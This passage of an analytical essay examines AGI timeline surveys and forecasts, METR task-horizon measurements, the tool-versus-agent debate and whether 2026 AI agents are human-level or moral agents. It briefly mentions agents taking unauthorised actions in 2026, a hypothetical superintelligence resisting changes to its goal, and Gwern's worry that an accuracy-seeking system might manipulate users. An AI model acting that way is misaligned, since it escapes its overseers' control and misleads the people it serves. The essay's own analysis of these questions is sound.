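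Enthusiasts can therefore cite the 2023 survey to say that researchers expect machines to surpass people by 2047, while sceptics can cite it for 2116. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, gives both dates, but most people who cite it mention only 2047.

Even specialists mix up the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, correctly warns that a change of wording moved the median forecast by more than 69 years. But it pairs 2047 with Müller and Bostrom's definition, which requires a machine to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The 2047 date came from AI Impacts' respondents, who were considering the harder standard of every task.

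Survey answers tend to imply later dates when respondents are given a year and asked for a probability than when they are given a probability and asked for a year. AI Impacts asks half its respondents each version so that neither version alone determines the result.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting a range instead of one date. It combines the answers about tasks and occupations into a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. The 80 per cent figure cannot be a simple average of the two published curves. The curve for occupations was still below 50 per cent in 2103, so the average would be below 75 per cent even if the curve for tasks had reached 100. The paper must have combined the answers in some other way, so the statistical method can also change the result by decades.

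Wording has had much less effect on answers about danger. In 2023, according to its *FAQ*, AI Impacts used four versions of the question about extinction or similarly bad outcomes. The median answer was 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the other.

### Who answers

Nine in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 did not reply. A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply hold different opinions from those who don't, and this is hard to check. For the 2023 survey, Grace's team found that most of the groups it could compare had replied at similar rates. This makes bias by country or seniority less likely, but it can't show whether people who find the subject silly were more likely to ignore the invitation.

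The invitation list may be a bigger problem. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds people to invite. Company researchers see new models first, and they may expect faster progress than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The interviews suggest a difference between the two groups, but there were too few to estimate its size.

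Surveying more researchers from AI companies might make the forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate. These researchers know more about the newest systems, but they also have careers, and often shares, that depend on rapid progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that surveys may already include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

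### The record of past forecasts

Surveys of expert opinion are useful for planning only if experts tend to be right. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tried to test this with a collection of published AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They found that forecasters tended to predict it 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Forecasts whose dates had already passed, such as those of the 1950s and 1960s, also looked much like those whose dates were still in the future.

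The similarity to failed forecasts is a fair reason for distrust. The habit of saying 15 to 25 years is harder to interpret, because people who expect AI in a hundred years seldom publish a date for it. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe researchers as arguing for AGI within the next twenty to one hundred years, a much wider range. Surveys partly avoid this selection problem by asking people who would not have volunteered a forecast. In 2016 AI Impacts' respondents expected to wait 45 years, far longer than the supposed 15 to 25. Their latest figure of 18 years falls within that range, but the expected wait has shortened steadily, which Armstrong and Sotala's pattern would not predict.

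In 2016 AI Impacts re-examined the data used to compare experts' predictions with non-experts' and reported that a spreadsheet error had corrupted it. The original finding, which many people still repeat, is therefore not evidence that experts have no special knowledge of when human-level AI will arrive. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* cites 2012 research for the claim that experts' long-term predictions were no more accurate than the public's. If this means Armstrong and Sotala, it also overstates what they found. They compared the dates that the two groups gave, and nobody in 2012 could measure the accuracy of a forecast for 2040.

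Experts and the public do differ in more recent work. Portfolio reports that in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, the public expected less progress than experts on 71 per cent of the questions. Experts thought generative AI would assist with 18 per cent of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10 per cent. In a few years it will be possible to say who was closer.

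Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In 2016 AI Impacts' respondents expected machines to write good high-school essays by 2026, and chatbots could do so by 2023. That forecast was too cautious, unlike those of the pioneers, which were much too bold. One task is not enough to conclude that experts are also too cautious about human-level AI, since essays may have been easier than they looked.

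Researchers also have no particular training in forecasting, as the 2023 survey acknowledged. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave a reason to doubt that training would help much. In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, he recalled that the field took thirty years to get from backpropagation to deep learning, and that many researchers in that period were sure backpropagation had no future. He wrote that they were wrong, but that it would not have been surprising if they had been right. He thought nobody knew how long the next advances would take, or whether deep learning would prove to be a dead end.

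Brooks's example counts against confident sceptics as much as confident enthusiasts, so the honest answer is a wide range of dates.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The main forecasts in late 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

| Source | What must happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, June 2026 | Most of the panel agree that AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
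| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test and assembles a model car, among other tests | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based Turing test, a school mathematics exam and a video-game test, among others | August 2028 |
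| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | 2027 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore about half of that, or 40 per cent, and the overall chance reaches 50 per cent only some years later. The institute's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave 2047 under the same condition.

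The institute once misstated one of its own results in a similar way. It had asked its experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23 per cent. Its report presented this as the probability of rapid progress. But an expert might answer 23 per cent because they saw a 23 per cent chance that the whole panel would say so, or because they were certain that about a quarter of the panel would say so whatever happened. According to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal helped point out the mistake.

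Differences in definition cannot explain the whole spread of forecasts. The harder Metaculus question requires a robot to build a model car, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes physical work, yet Metaculus users give a date almost two decades earlier. The Metaculus question is easier in one respect, because it requires only a fixed list of tests rather than success in every non-physical occupation. But much of the difference must come from what the two groups believe about AI.

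In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers, whose answers were closer to those of Metaculus. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years and 19.4 per cent in three to five, a total of 66 per cent by 2031. Only 3.9 per cent thought it impossible. Just over half thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, so some of those who expected AGI soon must also have expected the breakthrough soon.

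Cybernews also asked about superintelligence, and 12.7 per cent of respondents put it more than 25 years away. About two-thirds of Etzioni's Fellows had chosen that answer ten years earlier. The two groups are very different, and a poll of 103 people is weak evidence about the whole field, but sampling alone can't explain so large a difference.

The AI Futures Project has the earliest date and has revised it several times. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, partly because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Its author, 一色, who edits a Japanese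 technology site, had thought the original date close to fortune-telling.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" moved earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using such an AI. They relied mainly on measurements by METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete, judged by the time a skilled person would need. They now thought that this length was doubling about every four months instead of five and a half.

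Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder must manage from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, dividing the target by three saves 1.6 doublings, or about six months. A large part of the change therefore came from his judgement of what was necessary, which METR had not measured. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would. They also began to use estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

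In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now thought that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the milestone in the last row of the table, would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Previously Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it only an even chance by the end of 2028. The group warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

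The group's estimates have moved by years in both directions within twenty months. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but shifts this large mean the latest date needs a wide margin of error. That date also rests on an estimate for one company that METR itself gave as a broad range. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that the group was right to shorten its forecast but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent.

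Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubted the measurements themselves. Testers can score a task automatically only if it has a clear right answer, so their tasks are tidier than real work. Naam compared the forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its staff used AI for research. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. This is the right kind of evidence because an automated researcher would have to do untidy work, but four months at one company is a short record for predicting the next year.

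## Whether human-level independent agents exist in 2026

Forecasters disagree about when human-level machines will arrive, and some of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought they had already arrived. The original prediction also said that the machines would be independent agents, a claim people disputed long before anyone had a machine to test.

### Tools or agents

In 2003 Bostrom called AIs "potentially independent agents" and warned against treating them as mere tools. He limited the claim to general systems in a companion paper from the same year, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, allowing that a superintelligence able to think only about a restricted set of problems might remain a tool.

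Nick Bostrom thought a machine could be independent without rebelling. He imagined one superintelligence that was content to serve and another that cared only about making paperclips and resisted any attempt to change that goal. Each would make its own plans, although its designers had chosen its goal.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubted that general AI had to be an agent. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of future AI. He objected partly because its researchers assumed an advanced AI would act on its own.

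His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the user may follow it, adjust the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as a difference in one step:

- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, given the data it has, and then explains the result to the user.
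- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

A programmer who can separate the calculation from the action can always choose to build a tool. Karnofsky thought people should picture general AI as a tool by default, because practically all existing software could run as one.

His examples could not establish this, because Google Maps, Siri, a chess program and Watson are all specialised systems, and Bostrom had already accepted that such systems might be tools. The argument about separate steps was better because it did not depend on how general the system was.

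Karnofsky also considered the reply that people would build agents anyway, to gain power and get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone that reckless would not use the charity's safety theories either, so security measures were needed to prevent the launch of unsafe agents. That may be a good reason not to fund the charity, but it does not show that people would be content with tools.

Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that agent AIs are more useful than tool AIs and learn better. He also warns that a system that tries to give accurate answers could raise its accuracy by steering users towards easy questions, or by changing the world to make it more predictable. This danger arises only if the system chooses answers for their later effects, which the tool Karnofsky describes does not do.

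### Intelligence as a set of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, offered a more developed alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which he wrote at the Oxford institute that Bostrom directed. He expected general intelligence to come as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Agents would be one kind of product in the collection, and progress would not depend on them.

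Drexler reached this view by asking how AI would improve. If AI can eventually automate every human task, it can automate the tasks of AI research, and each automated task speeds up the rest. The result could be the explosive progress that Good predicted, but across an industry rather than in a single machine rewriting itself.

Drexler used translation as his example of a safe service. A translation system might need superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it only turns one text into another and then stops. Drexler saw no reason to give such a system long-term goals or the means to develop new AI. He concluded that independent, self-transforming agents would offer little that services could not provide more easily. He warned, however, that services could still help bad actors or make dangerous agents easier to build.

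### What happened when companies built agents

Chatbots at first supported Karnofsky's view. They could answer questions about law, medicine and programming, but they did nothing until somebody asked. This suggested that an AI system could have general ability without initiative, at least up to the chatbots' level.

Companies then turned the same kind of model into agents. A program gives the model a goal and a set of commands it may use. The model writes a command, the program runs it and returns the result, and the model uses the result to choose its next step. Karnofsky was right that acting is a separate step, but companies added it so easily that the separation offers little protection.

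Agents issue too many commands for a person to approve each one in practice. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each OpenAI researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 working days of agent activity per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. At peak times, two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. The agents would also be far less useful if somebody had to supervise every step.

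Drexler was right that AI would speed up AI research before it could do all of it, and that companies would sell agents as services for particular tasks. He expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems, but it came mostly from single models that can translate, write programs and discuss philosophy. His doubt about the value of agents is harder to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October, so agents are valuable to its researchers. But these agents work on tasks that people assign, whereas Drexler doubted the value of agents that would transform themselves without limit.

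Bostrom wrote, correctly, only that general AIs were *potentially* independent. Karnofsky was right that they could also be tools. People had to add independence to the models, and did so as soon as the models were good enough to make it worthwhile.

### How long a task

METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to measure these agents' ability with a single number. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. METR calculates it from more than a hundred software tasks that people have also attempted.

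An agent with a horizon of sixteen hours may need far less than sixteen hours to finish a task that takes a person that long. It also can't necessarily do everything a person does in two working days, because the horizon describes software tasks with clear instructions.

METR estimates the task length at which an agent fails half the time. Its estimates for early 2026 were about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had, because the method needs tasks on which the agent fails. Once an agent can do nearly every task in the collection, the estimate depends mainly on assumptions about how quickly success would decline on longer tasks.

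In March METR (2026) explained how much those assumptions mattered. Correcting one mistake in its statistical model lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20 per cent, while those of older models changed less. But when METR (2026) re-estimated fourteen models with a new set of tasks in January, most of the results stayed within the earlier margins of error. The trend up to 2025 is therefore fairly secure, but the latest values are doubtful.

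METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, but they fit METR's earlier trend.

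### Half the time or four times in five

An agent that succeeds half the time still needs somebody to check its work. Suppose a project has five stages, each as long as the agent's 50 per cent horizon, and nobody corrects the agent's mistakes. If the stages are independent, the agent's chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance at each stage, it would be 33 per cent. METR therefore also publishes an 80 per cent horizon, which is always shorter.

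OpenAI's figures for its own research allow a rough estimate of both horizons in ordinary work. OpenAI reports how often agents completed, without help, tasks that would take a person two to four hours or four to eight hours. The estimate assumes that the odds of success fall by the same factor whenever the task doubles in length, and takes 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two ranges. In October the odds were 46:54 for the shorter tasks and 35:65 for the longer ones, a fall by a factor of about 1.6. Extending the same pattern to even shorter tasks gives the last two rows.

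| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50 per cent horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80 per cent horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these assumptions, the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80 per cent horizon hardly changed. The last row is fragile because it extends the pattern to tasks much shorter than any in the data, but it agrees with Naam's observation that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon has grown slowly. OpenAI also warns that part of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate.

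A 50 per cent horizon of about two hours is far below the working week reported from METR's tests. The two measurements are not strictly comparable because they use different tasks and standards of success, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Naam finds the same pattern in data from Google. He still calls the abilities of today's systems impressive, and credits METR with trying to make its tests more realistic.

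### Unfamiliar games and matters of judgement

An AI's skill at programming could reflect training on a great many programs. The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI-3 test to avoid this problem by putting AI systems into unfamiliar, game-like environments where they have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve every environment, but the best AI scored below 1 per cent when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

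In September the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what information stays available to the model. The standard score is better for comparing models. The higher score is also relevant to whether a machine can do what people do, because a machine includes its software and people are allowed to take notes. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

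Agents do worse when success is a matter of judgement. In one task in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to assess. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Training probably explains part of the difference. Companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can check a proof or a program in seconds, so a model can practise on huge numbers of them. Nobody can check so quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice. If this is the main cause, the gap could persist even while scores on checkable tasks keep rising.

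### Who directs the work

AI companies have a strong incentive to automate their own research, so their agents are a good test of independence. In September OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days while people direct it and set the priorities. The same month Anthropic said that Claude, under human supervision, "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

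METR examined Anthropic's research from the inside between August and late October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff said research was advancing mainly with AI assistance and less through fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that the autonomous part would soon grow. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is consistent with this if "leading" a piece of work still leaves people to choose and review it, but the word makes the AI's work sound more independent than it is.

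Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help competitors. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them with little thought and because speeding up one person's work does not necessarily speed up a whole company by as much.

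Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi quotes her and argues that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, may be less than a year away. They may be right about the speed, but acceleration is weak evidence of independence, because a tool that only does what a researcher asks can also double the pace of research.

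OpenAI's November report gives more direct evidence. Agents succeeded without help in 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, names research judgement, software quality and planning as the agents' weak points and says they need close supervision.

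The report also covered where the ideas came from. According to Infobae, the researchers responsible for GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming assistant. One researcher credited Codex with identifying key insights. Another said that the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The teams responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named.

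These are only a few recollections, and people sometimes misremember where an idea came from. Still, the change between two models released about two months apart is noticeable. One of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas for much longer. Others complained that agents lacked research taste and produced "AI slop" that somebody had to check before running it at scale.

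AI agents also took actions in 2026 that nobody had authorised. These actions show that an agent can choose means its owners did not intend, which is part of what Bostrom meant by making its own plans. But an agent may overstep its instructions while pursuing the goal it was given, so the actions do not show that it has chosen its own goals.

### Whether any system is human-level

Whether human-level independent agents exist in 2026 depends largely on the definition. Today's agents clearly fall short of AI Impacts' standard, which covers every task, since they need help with most of OpenAI's longer research tasks. It is harder to rule out that they meet Müller and Bostrom's easier standard, which covers only most professions, because most of the detailed evidence concerns programming and AI research, and little of it covers the work of accountants, teachers or lawyers.

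Those who think agents have reached human level can fairly object that failing at the tasks used for comparison would disqualify most people too. Most adults could not design an AI evaluation that METR's staff would find useful, or write the code that runs a large language model.

They can also point to how much researchers value their agents. In an internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. OpenAI also asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. The sacrifice was hypothetical, and people who build AI may value it more than others do. But the answers suggest that these researchers already regard agents as partial substitutes for colleagues, which is close to Bostrom's idea that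 economists might count such machines as labour.

The sceptics base their case on the work that tests leave out. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed METR's move towards testing them. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with OpenAI's own work also supports the sceptics' case.

The sceptics have the better argument if human-level intelligence means the ability to do the range of intellectual work a person can do. A competent office worker plans a project, notices when it is going wrong and decides what matters, and few employers would keep one who needed help with half of all three-hour tasks. Agents are weakest at these skills. But they are much better than most people at mathematics and programming, so it is also misleading to call them "below human level". Because their abilities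 are distributed so differently from a person's, a machine may surpass every human in some fields long before it reaches the ordinary human level in all of them.

### Whether they are moral agents

The question of tools and agents also matters for ethics. The philosopher John Sullins argued that if robots and AI are merely tools, moral responsibility always lies with the user, and it makes no sense to speak of artificial moral agents. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review of thirteen papers, take up this point and list three criteria that an artificial moral agent must satisfy:

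- Interactivity: it responds to its surroundings and interprets situations from what it receives.
- Autonomy: it acts without direct human input at the time.
- Adaptability: it can handle varied situations of differing complexity.

Today's agents satisfy all three criteria to some degree. On this approach, an observer then judges whether their actions stay within some moral threshold, without considering what goes on inside them. This makes the question answerable, but the standard is low, because a trading program could meet the criteria without any representation of right and wrong.

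Several works in the review set further conditions. Hallamaa and Kalliokoski hold that AI lacks the reflective self-control that responsibility requires. The roboticist Amanda Sharkey argues that machines do not care about human lives and only decide as if they did. She also thinks they can never be wholly responsible, because people always help to create or train them. That second argument would imply that no human is wholly responsible either, since parents and teachers help to form everyone. Her first argument is stronger, and better test scores do not refute it.

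Bostrom had already separated moral reasoning from moral motivation in 2003. He wrote that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, but that its designers would still have to give it good motives. A machine could therefore excel at moral reasoning and still behave badly. METR found that models are worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that they do not yet excel at moral reasoning, although scoring arguments is only a small part of it.

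Küçükuncular (2026), in *Robots and AI are not one moral category*, thinks that people often misunderstand one another when they ask whether a system is ethical, because they may mean the quality of its reasoning, its effects in a particular setting, or the arrangements for holding somebody responsible. A model might reason well in a conversation and still do harm because a company has put it in charge of something without adequate oversight.

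He also distinguishes robots from AI without a body. A robot can collide with a person or block a doorway, so even a stupid one raises questions of physical safety. Software does harm by other means, such as deciding who gets an interview or persuading people of something false. Most of the agents discussed here are software, and they already have ethical consequences, which is all Moor required of his weakest kind of agent.

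Reiter and colleagues cite experiments in which people respond to mistakes by machines with much the same anger as to mistakes by humans. If people think the harm was intentional, they often blame the AI as well as its developers and the company. This evidence about human psychology cannot show that the machine deserves the blame. Küçükuncular warns that describing software as an agent can spread responsibility so widely within an organisation that nobody has to answer for the result.

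A language model looks like an explicit ethical agent in Moor's terms if it can identify the moral considerations in an unfamiliar case and determine which should prevail. Critics can reply that it only imitates moral reasoning in its training data, and there is no generally accepted way to tell the difference. The case for calling it a full ethical agent is much weaker, because that requires consciousness and free will, and nobody has shown that any AI has either. Machine ethics was probably not a premature subject in 2006, since within twenty years companies were giving agents work in which moral mistakes matter.

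### The prediction in parts

The table separates the abilities that the prediction combined. "Disputed" means that informed people disagree about the evidence or what would meet the criterion.

| Criterion | Evidence in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One system works in many intellectual fields | The same models write programs, do mathematics and discuss philosophy | Met |
| Human level on tasks with checkable answers | Near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 score with one harness, 62.7% with the other; week-long software tasks in METR's tests, much shorter ones at OpenAI | Disputed |
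| Human level on work that needs judgement | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful | Unmet |
| Reliable without supervision | 79% success at monitoring training runs, 25% at writing code to run models | Unmet |
| Makes its own plans to reach a given goal | Agents choose and carry out many steps without approval | Met |
| Decides for itself what to work on | People still set research priorities at OpenAI | Unmet |
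| Explicit moral reasoning | Models can weigh moral considerations, but critics may call this imitation | Disputed |
| Full moral agency | Nobody has shown that any AI has consciousness or free will | Unmet |
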